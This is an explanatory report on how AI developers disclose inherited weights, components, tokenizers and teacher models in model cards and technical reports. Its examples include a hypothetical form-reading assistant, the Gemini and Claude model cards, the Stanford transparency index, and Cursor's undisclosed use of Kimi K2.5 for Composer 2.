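# How AI developers disclose reused weights and inherited components in model documentation

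## What a model can inherit and where this is written down

Most developers of AI models build on an existing model by copying its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), reusing one of its parts, or training a new model on its answers. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models and components it was built from. Customers, researchers and regulators mostly learn about lineage from the documents that a developer publishes with a model. Lineage matters to them because a flaw in the source model may reappear in the new one, the results of safety tests on the source may no longer hold after further training, and the source's licence may bind whoever builds on it.

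Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for transparency. One criterion was whether a company named the models its main model derives from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New companies and new criteria may account for part of that fall, but most of the companies scored in both years also lost points.

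### An imagined assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that answers questions about photographed forms and invoices, in English and Hindi. It downloads a language model, here called Alder. Alder handles only text, so the company adds a vision encoder called Heron, a separate network that turns images into numbers. It then trains a small network, called a projector, to convert Heron's output into the form that Alder uses for words. The company also needs many good answers about forms. Paying people to write them would be slow and expensive, so it has a third model, Quill, write 400,000 of them. It trains the combined system on those answers and releases the result as FormReader.

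This is close to how such products are usually built. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) describes a standard set-up in which the vision encoder is usually frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training, while the language model and the projector are trained. LLaVA, an early assistant of this kind, was trained on examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) notes that LLaVA-OneVision, one of LLaVA's successors, combines the vision encoder SigLIP with the language model Qwen-2.

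### What the company took, and what it could have taken

The company took all of Alder's weights and fine-tuned them, which means it trained them further on a smaller, more specific dataset. If it had first trained Alder on another large round of general text, that step would count as continued pretraining. In both cases, the resulting model starts from everything Alder had learned and keeps a good deal of it.

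Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested how much a fine-tuned model's cognitive biases depend on its base model. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds. They then measured 32 biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a base had more similar bias patterns than models that shared only fine-tuning data. The main experiments used a light form of fine-tuning that changes few weights, which could exaggerate the base model's influence, but fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the same conclusion. Cognitive biases are not safety properties, so the finding applies to refusals or dangerous knowledge only by analogy.

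The company could instead have trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside Alder while Alder's own weights stay frozen. Removing the adapter would restore the original Alder, but after full fine-tuning the original can be recovered only from a saved copy. Developers often call both methods "fine-tuning". In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out that the term may mean updating every weight, freezing some layers and training the rest, or training an adapter. A statement that FormReader is "fine-tuned from Alder" therefore doesn't show how much of Alder is unchanged.

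A merge combines the weights of several parent models into one model, typically by averaging them. Each parent may have parents of its own. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that a model may result from several undocumented reuse steps, and merges make such a history especially hard to reconstruct.

Heron is a single component, and a model that reuses a component also inherits its weaknesses. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how many coloured squares vision models could read in a grid. They compared the SigLIP2 encoder as released with the copy inside Qwen3-VL-8B, an assistant whose developers had trained the encoder further. They trained a small network, called a probe, to recover the colours directly from the encoder's output. On a 32 × 32 grid, the probe recovered 75% of the squares from the original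 encoder and all of them from Qwen's copy. On a 64 × 64 grid, the figures were 47% and 55%, where guessing would give about 33%. The extra training helped, but several of the original blind spots stayed in much the same places.

This is a worrying flaw for a product that reads invoices to inherit, but the encoder is not the main obstacle. When Qwen3-VL had to answer in words, it was already close to guessing on a 12 × 12 grid, long before the encoder lost the information.

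Less visibly, the company took Alder's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. The tokenizer comes with the weights because a model's input layer fits one vocabulary, and a new vocabulary would mean retraining that layer. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The Hindi text needed 5.15 times as many tokens as the English with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, and 1.53 times as many with o200k, a newer tokenizer from OpenAI. Providers commonly charge by the token, so FormReader's Hindi customers could pay several times more because of a choice Alder's developer made. Câmara founded a company that builds a competing design, and one legal text is a narrow sample, but anyone can repeat the count with public tools.

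The company took only outputs from Quill. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Here, Quill is the teacher model, FormReader is the student, and Quill's answers are synthetic data. FormReader inherits none of Quill's weights, but it does inherit some of its behaviour. If Quill misreads a smudged total, FormReader learns the wrong answer as though it were right, and *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists hallucinations and bias among the things that can spread into a dataset this way. Traits may even pass through unrelated data. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a teacher told to be obsessed with cats wrote number sequences, and students trained on them sometimes came to favour cats too, though *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a particular fine-tuning method. Some developers make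 a point of not using a teacher. The results tables in *Molmo2* (2026), for example, carry the label "no distillation" beside the model family's open data.

Finally, a developer can copy an architecture, the plan of a model's layers and their connections, along with the code that runs it, and then train from random starting weights. The new model may inherit a bug in the code, but it inherits none of the source model's learned behaviour, such as its opinions, knowledge and refusals. Laboratories often borrow designs from one another. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka finds that one type of layer in Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is essentially the same as in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot's earlier K2 differs only slightly in design from DeepSeek-V3, and Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on K2, describes a long series of experiments that Moonshot ran before it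 began to train the model. Calling K2 "based on DeepSeek-V3" would be defensible, but it would mislead almost all readers, because Moonshot reused a design rather than weights.

### The documents, and who reads them

The model card is the document most people see. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page record with fields for version, licence, intended use and training data, but none for a parent model. Today its typical reader is an engineer choosing a model to build on.

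On Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open models, the card is a text file with machine-readable fields at the top. One of these, `base_model`, holds the name of the source model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations that the field can express: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version (a copy that stores the weights less precisely to save memory). A merge can list several parents. FormReader's company could enter Alder in this field, but none of the four relations describes a borrowed encoder or a teacher model, so it would have to mention Heron and Quill in the text below. It could also leave them out, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that developers may publish a model with an incomplete card or no card. Some developers disclose more than is required. NVIDIA (2025), for example, named the vision encoder and the language model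 separately in its card for Nemotron Nano 12B V2 VL.

System cards are longer and deal mainly with safety. Large laboratories publish them with major releases, and safety researchers, journalists and government staff read them. Because a system card contains the test results, it is the natural place to state whether a result comes from the new model or its predecessor.

Researchers who want to know how a developer trained a model go to the technical report. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), for example, describes a model very like FormReader, with sound added. It names the language model, the vision encoder (C-RADIOv4-H) and the audio encoder (Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2), as well as models that helped to write or correct the training data, including Qwen3-VL, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS. It also describes which parts NVIDIA trained at each stage, which few model cards do. NVIDIA first trained only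 the vision projector, then trained the language model and the vision encoder as well, so a reader can tell that the encoder in the finished product differs from the C-RADIOv4-H available for download.

Licences sometimes require developers to disclose publicly what a model is derived from. Câmara notes that the licence of Meta's Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name.

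The configuration file has the fewest human readers. It lists a model's architecture and dimensions so that software can load it, and outsiders search it for clues when the other documents give none. These clues can be misleading. *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of the K2 release that Liu co-authored, includes a script named `configuration_deepseek.py`. Someone who knew only about that file might accuse Moonshot of copying DeepSeek's weights, but a shared design is enough to explain the name.

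### Five questions for a disclosure

Whatever the document, a reader who wants to rely on it needs answers to five questions.

1. Which source did the developer use, and in which exact version? Developers fix and introduce faults between versions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted the version on the card partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right model.
2. What did the developer take: all the weights, a component, an adapter, a tokenizer, outputs, or only the design?
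3. What did the developer change afterwards, and what did it leave frozen?
4. Which of the source's safety results and known flaws does the developer assume still hold, and which did it test again?
5. Can an outsider check any of this?

Suppose FormReader's card contains only one sentence about what the model inherits: "FormReader is based on Alder and uses advanced vision technology." The table compares this with a full statement the same company could have written.

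| Question | The one-sentence version | A full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Alder, no version; no mention of Heron or Quill | Alder 8B, version 2.1; Heron 3; Quill 5, used through its paid service in June 2026 |
| What the company took | Unclear: "based on" could mean weights, an adapter or a design | All of Alder's weights and its tokenizer; all of Heron's weights; 400,000 answers from Quill |
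| What it changed | No information | Trained a new projector; fine-tuned all of Alder's weights on Quill's answers; left Heron frozen |
| Safety results and flaws | No information, so readers may assume that Alder's published results apply | Repeated Alder's refusal tests in English but not in Hindi; did not retest Heron's known trouble with dense tables |
| Outside checks | None offered | Published FormReader's weights, links to the exact Alder and Heron files, and a sample of Quill's answers |

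The short sentence is hard to object to because nothing in it is false. The full statement is less flattering because it includes a gap in the Hindi tests and a weakness that nobody rechecked. But a buyer in Delhi who reads it knows which test to run before signing a contract.

The fifth question limits how far readers can rely on the answers to the other four, because a company can write a detailed statement that is wrong. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026 and describes the `base_model` field as optional, unverified and frequently absent. As an example of what can result, it cites Reflection-70B, which its promoters advertised in September 2024 as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. Volunteers then compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

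Some parts of FormReader are easier for an outsider to check than others. The company left Heron frozen, so the encoder inside FormReader should match the public file exactly, and comparing the two would confirm it. Fine-tuning changed Alder's weights, so showing that FormReader was built from them takes a statistical test. FormReader contains no weights copied from Quill to compare, and a published sample of the 400,000 answers does not prove where the rest came from.

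If researchers report a year later that Heron 3 skips the bottom row of crowded tables, a customer with the full statement can work out that FormReader contains the same encoder, unchanged, and can recheck the invoices it has processed. Customers who were given only the one-sentence version have no reason to think the report concerns them.

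## Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude: how labs describe reuse of their own models

Google and Anthropic, which make the Gemini and Claude models, often describe reuse of their own earlier models in a single sentence. This lineage should be easy to disclose, because a developer building on its own model knows what it reused, isn't restricted by a supplier's licence, and has already tested the source.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes what Google then called its most advanced model for complex tasks. The card has a field for "model dependencies", a term that European Union forms also use for the earlier models a new one is based on. Google's entry is "Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro." Google repeats this sentence in four other fields, usually with a link to the Gemini 3 Pro card from November 2025.

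### The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, field by field

Ten fields in the nine-page card refer to the older document. The table separates them from the fields where Google wrote new entries.

| Field | What Google published for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | New entry: up to 1 million tokens in, 64,000 out |
| Architecture | Reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Training data and its processing (two fields) | Reference |
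| Hardware and software (two fields) | Reference |
| Benchmark results and intended use | New entries |
| Known limitations and acceptable use (two fields) | Reference |
| Safety policies and approach to safety evaluation (two fields) | Reference |
| Automated safety scores | New tests, reported as differences from Gemini 3 Pro |
| Human red teaming | New tests, reported in words |
| Risks and mitigations | Reference |
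| Frontier safety | New tests in five domains, with a link to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's automated scores barely differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. Text safety changed by +0.10%, multilingual safety by +0.11%, image safety by -0.33%, tone by +0.02% and unjustified refusals by -0.08%. Google uses colour to show whether each change is good or bad. Google states in later cards that lower is better for everything except tone, and by that standard Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly worse on text and multilingual safety and slightly better on the rest.

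These figures compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, so none of them is an absolute rate. The Gemini 3 Pro card in turn compares that model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable because it keeps changing the tests. Readers therefore learn that Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as safe as Gemini 3 Pro, but they can't add up the differences across cards to work out how safe either model is.

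In human red teaming, specialists outside the development team try to make the model misbehave. Google reports, without giving figures, that Gemini 3.1 Pro met its launch thresholds for child safety and performed similarly to Gemini 3 Pro on content safety generally.

The frontier safety section is much more informative. Google tests for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It defines a "critical capability level" for each danger, with a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no critical level, but several results differed from those of Gemini 3 Pro:

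- On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, the average rose from 1.04 to 1.27. In one task the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, where the human reference solution took 94.
- Cyber capabilities increased. Both models had passed the alert threshold.
- On three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time.
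- In manipulation tests, the largest measured effect on people's beliefs was the same as before, an odds ratio of 3.6 against a comparison without AI.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but its capabilities were not close to the older model's, so Google was right to test again. For more detail, the card links to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report may explain the methods, but it dates from November, three months before the card's results.

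For the fields that Google did not redo, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card links to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which lists hallucinations, occasional slowness or timeouts, and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 as limitations. The main risks it lists are vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and answers that may get worse over a conversation with many turns. Google adds that jailbreak resistance had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. That comparison covers only the two older models, so it does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro resists jailbreaks better or worse than either.

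Repeating a weakness from the earlier card is at least cautious, since at worst it warns readers about something Google has since fixed. A new weakness that appears on neither card is a greater danger. There are also small signs that Google reused text without much checking. A footnote on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card describes the tone score as a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the column above it compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro.

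### What "based on" could mean

At least four ways of making Gemini 3.1 Pro would fit the phrase.

1. Google took the finished Gemini 3 Pro and trained its weights further. The new model would then start with the old one's refusals and habits, though further training could weaken them.
2. Google went back to a copy saved after pretraining, before the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and redid that later stage. The knowledge would carry over, but Google would have taught the safety behaviour anew.
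3. Google distilled Gemini 3 Pro into a different set of weights.
4. Google reused the design and the training data but started from random weights.

The first two readings seem the most natural, since the two models accept the same inputs and Google refers to one description for both architectures. But the card doesn't name a method, and outsiders can't compare the weights because Google keeps them private.

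Google also uses the phrase for other models, which makes it harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) both describe their models as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". Flash-Lite is a low-cost model meant for bulk work such as translation. Low-cost models are usually smaller, and a smaller network cannot hold all of a larger one's weights, so distillation is plausible here, although Google does not confirm it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) uses the same words for an image generator. Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, so Google must have added or changed something to make it generate images.

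Google DeepMind was more exact in the dependencies field for Gemini 3 Pro, where it wrote: "This model is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model." That clearly answers the question about weights but leaves open whether the model was distilled from others, because the training data included "AI-generated synthetic data" and Google did not name the models that generated it.

The robotics cards fall in between. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a model that helps robots reason about physical space. The model is "based on Gemini 3.5 Flash", and Google trained it on the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus extra datasets of "embodied reasoning" tasks. The card identifies the kind of data added, but not whether Google trained existing weights on it or trained from scratch on the whole mixture. For known limitations, Google refers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose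 model, though it separately tells users not to rely on the robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. An earlier card, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026), gives the source as Gemini 3.0 Flash in one field and as the "Gemini 3.0 model family" in another.

References to earlier model cards also form chains. For the architecture of Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). That card refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). The chain continues through the Gemini 3 Flash card and ends, after five links, at the Gemini 3 Pro card. This last card briefly describes a different model from ten months earlier as a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network works on each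 token.

In its Flash model cards, Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.7 Flash a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This may be because Google DeepMind trained older weights further on newer data, but training a model from scratch on a mixture of old and new data would produce the same pattern.

### Claude: the same weights, and an "upgrade"

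Anthropic (2026) released two products from one model in June. According to the system card for both, Claude Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", but the safeguards differ. Fable 5 is open to general users and comes with classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, without the relevant safeguards.

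This sentence lets a reader work out which test results apply to which product. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would get, and it said it would note which one it used each time. If Mythos 5 resists a kind of manipulation because of its training, Fable 5 should too, but results that depend on the classifiers don't transfer in the same way. When a classifier in Anthropic's own apps detects a risky request, the app passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, even though its own weights are far more capable.

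A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced the model as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8". The card runs to more than 190 pages, so lack of space can't explain the short description. "Upgrade" places Opus 5 in the product range and implies that it is better, but doesn't indicate whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 further or started again. The training section mentions pretraining followed by fine-tuning but doesn't identify the starting weights, and neither does an almost identical passage in the Fable and Mythos card. Both list synthetic data "generated by other models" without naming the models.

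Anthropic carries safety conclusions from one model to another based on measured capability rather than ancestry. If a stronger model stays below a danger threshold, a weaker one should too. Anthropic says it judged the risk of automated AI research this way for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, using a limit "inherited from a more capable prior model". Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had no such limit to use and tested it directly.

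This reasoning applies even if the two models share no weights, but it requires good evidence that the new model is weaker in the domain concerned. For Opus 5, the evidence on biological and chemical weapons was mixed. On automated tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 and in some cases slightly better. It relied on additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger and that Opus 5 stayed below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Anthropic also says that, for models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive studies such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

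### What the Stanford index asks

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues, the lineage criterion is "Is the model(s) the model is derived from disclosed?" The scoring rule is stricter than the question. According to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, a company earns the point by naming every model that its own directly depends on and the method it used, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, or by stating that its model derives from no other.

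Google answered "Yes" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and described it as "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series of models". Stanford CRFM scored this answer zero, reasoning that continuing a series does not show whether one model was made from another. It gave DeepSeek the point for R1, noting that DeepSeek had named DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base and identified the training method it applied.

Anthropic also received credit for Claude 4. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* states that Anthropic develops its Claude models independently and does not derive or fine-tune them from "other frontier models". The scorers took this to mean that Claude derives from no model at all, which seems generous. The statement could easily refer only to competitors' models, which would leave open whether one Claude model starts from another. Anthropic also withheld the sources of its synthetic data in the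 same report.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of four indicators that includes model ancestry, so at most seven of the 13 companies can have earned the ancestry point. The index came out before Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5. Under its rule, "based on Gemini 3 Pro" would name a model but give no method, and "upgrade" would not establish that Opus 5 derives from Opus 4.8.

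### Are there good reasons to be brief?

Companies often cite trade secrets when withholding information. Stanford CRFM records that Google withheld the amount of computing power it used, saying that competitors could combine the figure with other details to work out its approach, and that Anthropic gave a similar answer about synthetic data. But when the index asked about ancestry, Google did not claim secrecy because it believed it had answered the question.

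Disclosing that a model was "fine-tuned from Gemini 3 Pro" probably wouldn't give away much more than labs have already revealed. Google ruled out fine-tuning for Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic confirmed shared weights for Fable 5. A lab might still want to keep rivals from learning that a new version came from a few weeks of further training rather than a full pretraining run, since that would tell them something about the lab's costs and pace.

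A better defence is that where a model's weights came from matters little if the lab tests the finished model. Anthropic comes close to doing this. It states that its evaluations of Opus 5 used the final version with its safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. Those tests found that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes up facts slightly more often, a decline nobody could have inferred from the word "upgrade".

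For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the defence covers the automated scores, the red teaming and the frontier evaluation, but not jailbreak resistance or long conversations, because the new card has no result for either. Those were the two main risks on the older card. A link to that card can't show whether such properties survive further training, which has to be tested by experiment.

The defence is weakest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out about three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind repeated the automated safety tests and found that the multilingual score had worsened by 5.4 percentage points, while no other score moved by more than 1.1. Google called this a slight regression, and its reviewers judged nearly all of the flagged failures to be false alarms or not egregious. Even so, a closely related model had changed noticeably in one respect, and Google would not have known this without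 repeating the tests.

Google published no new table of frontier safety results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It stated that its assessments had found no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant domains, and that "based on Gemini 3.7 Flash results" the model was unlikely to reach any dangerous level. Google usually justifies testing at intervals by arguing that a model below the alert threshold leaves a safety margin for later models. But Google DeepMind had found Gemini 3.7 Flash above the alert threshold for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so the margin in those two domains was already partly used up. The conclusion about Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on the assessments that found no increase, and the model card gives no figures for them. The card does advertise better performance in software engineering, which is also useful for cyberattacks.

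## Composer 2: a product that did not name its base model

Google described Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", but Anysphere did not name the base model of Composer 2, the coding model it launched on 19 March 2026. Anysphere, a San Francisco company usually known by the name of its programming tool, Cursor, had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Moonshot in Beijing. Customers learned this from another user rather than from the company.

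### From launch to admission

Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, is mostly about prices and coding benchmarks. Cursor credited the improvement over Composer 1.5 to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided a far stronger base for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. A specialist could tell from the word "continued" that Cursor had started with an existing model. But the only "base" in the post is the one Cursor produced, so other readers could easily conclude that Cursor had built the whole model itself.

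Within hours of the launch, a developer who posts as Fynn found the base model's name. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, a program that sits between an application and the internet, and read the requests. One contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. In it, "kimi-k2p5-rl" stands for Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, but most other accounts credit outside users.

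An identifier is only a clue to a model's origin, as the "deepseek" script in Moonshot's own K2 release showed. Cursor keeps Composer's weights private, so outsiders couldn't compare them with Kimi's and could not be sure of the connection until Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed it. Co-founder Aman Sanger then wrote that it "was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base next time.

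In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Some Moonshot employees had apparently not known this. On a personal blog, deepakness reports in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* that several of them posted that Cursor had never approached Moonshot for a licence, and later deleted the posts. This is one blogger's reconstruction, but it is consistent with Cursor having dealt with Fireworks rather than Moonshot.

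### What Cursor disclosed later

Later in March, Cursor published the far more open *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and gives its size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor had compared Kimi K2.5 on internal tests with GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, both also from Chinese developers. Kimi K2.5 did best on questions about programming facts, scoring 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi because it performed strongly overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

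Cursor then continued Kimi's pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which updated all the weights. The report therefore identifies the base model, states that Cursor reused its weights, and broadly describes how Cursor changed them. Cursor doesn't say whether it kept the part of Kimi K2.5 that reads images.

In a post on Cursor's blog, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush introduced the report and thanked the Kimi team. Cursor also added a link to the report in its original launch post, but in early April the launch post still didn't name Kimi.

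Cursor kept Sanger's promise with its next model. On 18 May, it wrote in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model used "the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The notice for users, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, has a bullet point headed "Built on Kimi K2.5". By December 2026, the product page, *Composer*, had a section on the base model.

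Some of the lineage is still undisclosed. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not name the model that generated them. Cursor also did not disclose its additional training data.

### A quarter of what?

Robinson defended Cursor by pointing to how much work it had done itself. According to VentureBeat, Robinson said that about a quarter of the total computing power used for training came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) uses similar wording. The Decoder instead reports that a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base.

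Robinson's claim could mean that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot in total, including reinforcement learning, or in pretraining alone. The product page for Composer 2.5 makes the first reading more likely, because it attributes 85% of compute to "additional training and RL". But the technical report has no compute totals for either company, so outsiders can't check the claim under either reading.

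Even an exact figure for Moonshot's share of the compute would not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour Composer inherited. If Moonshot used 100 units of compute, Cursor would have added about 300 for Composer 2 and about 570 for Composer 2.5. Moonshot's share falls from 25% to 15%, although Cursor started from the same checkpoint both times. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart divides the 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, since Kimi K2.5 was itself built on Kimi K2.

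Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute while changing the weights only a little, because the model must attempt each task many times. Cursor found that the changes from one training step compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", whereas a full copy of a trillion-weight model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Small changes add up over many steps, but the amount of compute used is a poor measure of how much the weights changed overall.

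Benchmark scores show how uneven the effect was. The table gives results from Cursor's own test set-up.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's internal coding tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5 on the last benchmark was 73.0. By that figure, all of Cursor's training gained less than one point.

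These benchmarks measure only coding. Before the base became known, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model exclusively on code, according to The Decoder. That can describe only Cursor's part of the training, since Cursor calls its starting point a "strong general-purpose model". Composer 2 may still retain much of what Kimi K2.5 learned about politics, chemistry and which requests to refuse. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with a common base kept similar biases after different fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect some of this to survive. The compute share may matter in European Union law on modified models, but customers who want to know how Composer behaves have to test it.

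### Licences as a disclosure rule

A user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* asked why Cursor had not displayed Kimi's name as the licence required. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with an added condition that large commercial products display the model's name. Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License and Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B also contain naming clauses.

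| | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies whose commercial product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Anyone who distributes the model or offers a product containing it | Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to make or improve a model they release |
| What they must display | "Kimi K2.5" | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" |
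| Where | User interface | Website, interface, blog post, about page or documentation | Product documentation |
| Who can enforce it | Moonshot | Meta | Alibaba |

Meta's rule that a derivative's name must begin with "Llama" also covers released models trained on Llama 3.1's outputs. The Llama and Qwen clauses can therefore require developers to disclose a teacher model as well as a base model. Moonshot's clause covers only the software and works derived from it, and it exempts small companies. It is stricter about placement, though, because a line in the documentation doesn't satisfy it. The label it requires also identifies the exact version, which "Built with Llama" does not. Alibaba has released many other Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such display rule.

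Cursor was well below 100 million users but probably above the revenue limit. It had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, which is more than $80 million a month. Cursor could argue that only revenue from Composer counts, or that its arrangement with Fireworks replaced the public terms. The companies have not published that arrangement, so the public can't tell whether Cursor broke the licence. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor "may not originally have been meeting" its attribution requirements.

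Licences are a weak way to inform customers because ordinarily only the developer that granted the licence can enforce it. Moonshot was entitled to settle for the publicity and take no action. A bank whose programmers use Cursor has a stronger interest in knowing the base model's name, but it isn't a party to the licence.

Studies of public repositories suggest that developers often ignore licence terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that in 35.5% of cases where a model passed into an application, developers dropped restrictive terms by relicensing under permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees of models on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, often violating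 the parent's terms.

Both studies compared the licences that developers declared and did not check whether products display "Built with Llama". They also depend on public records, and a company that offers a model only through its own application, as Cursor does, has no public repository to audit.

### The case for building on Kimi, and what buyers need to know

Developers release open weights so that others can build on them. Moonshot described Cursor's work as part of "the open model ecosystem we love to support", and The Decoder calls building on open models common and often the smarter choice for a company whose strength is its editor. VentureBeat adds that Western developers offered few open models of comparable size and ability at the time. Even the congressional committees investigating Cursor acknowledge, in the House Homeland Security Committee's July update *Chairmen Garbarino,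 Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), that Chinese open-weight models can offer lower costs, more customisation and less dependence on a few suppliers.

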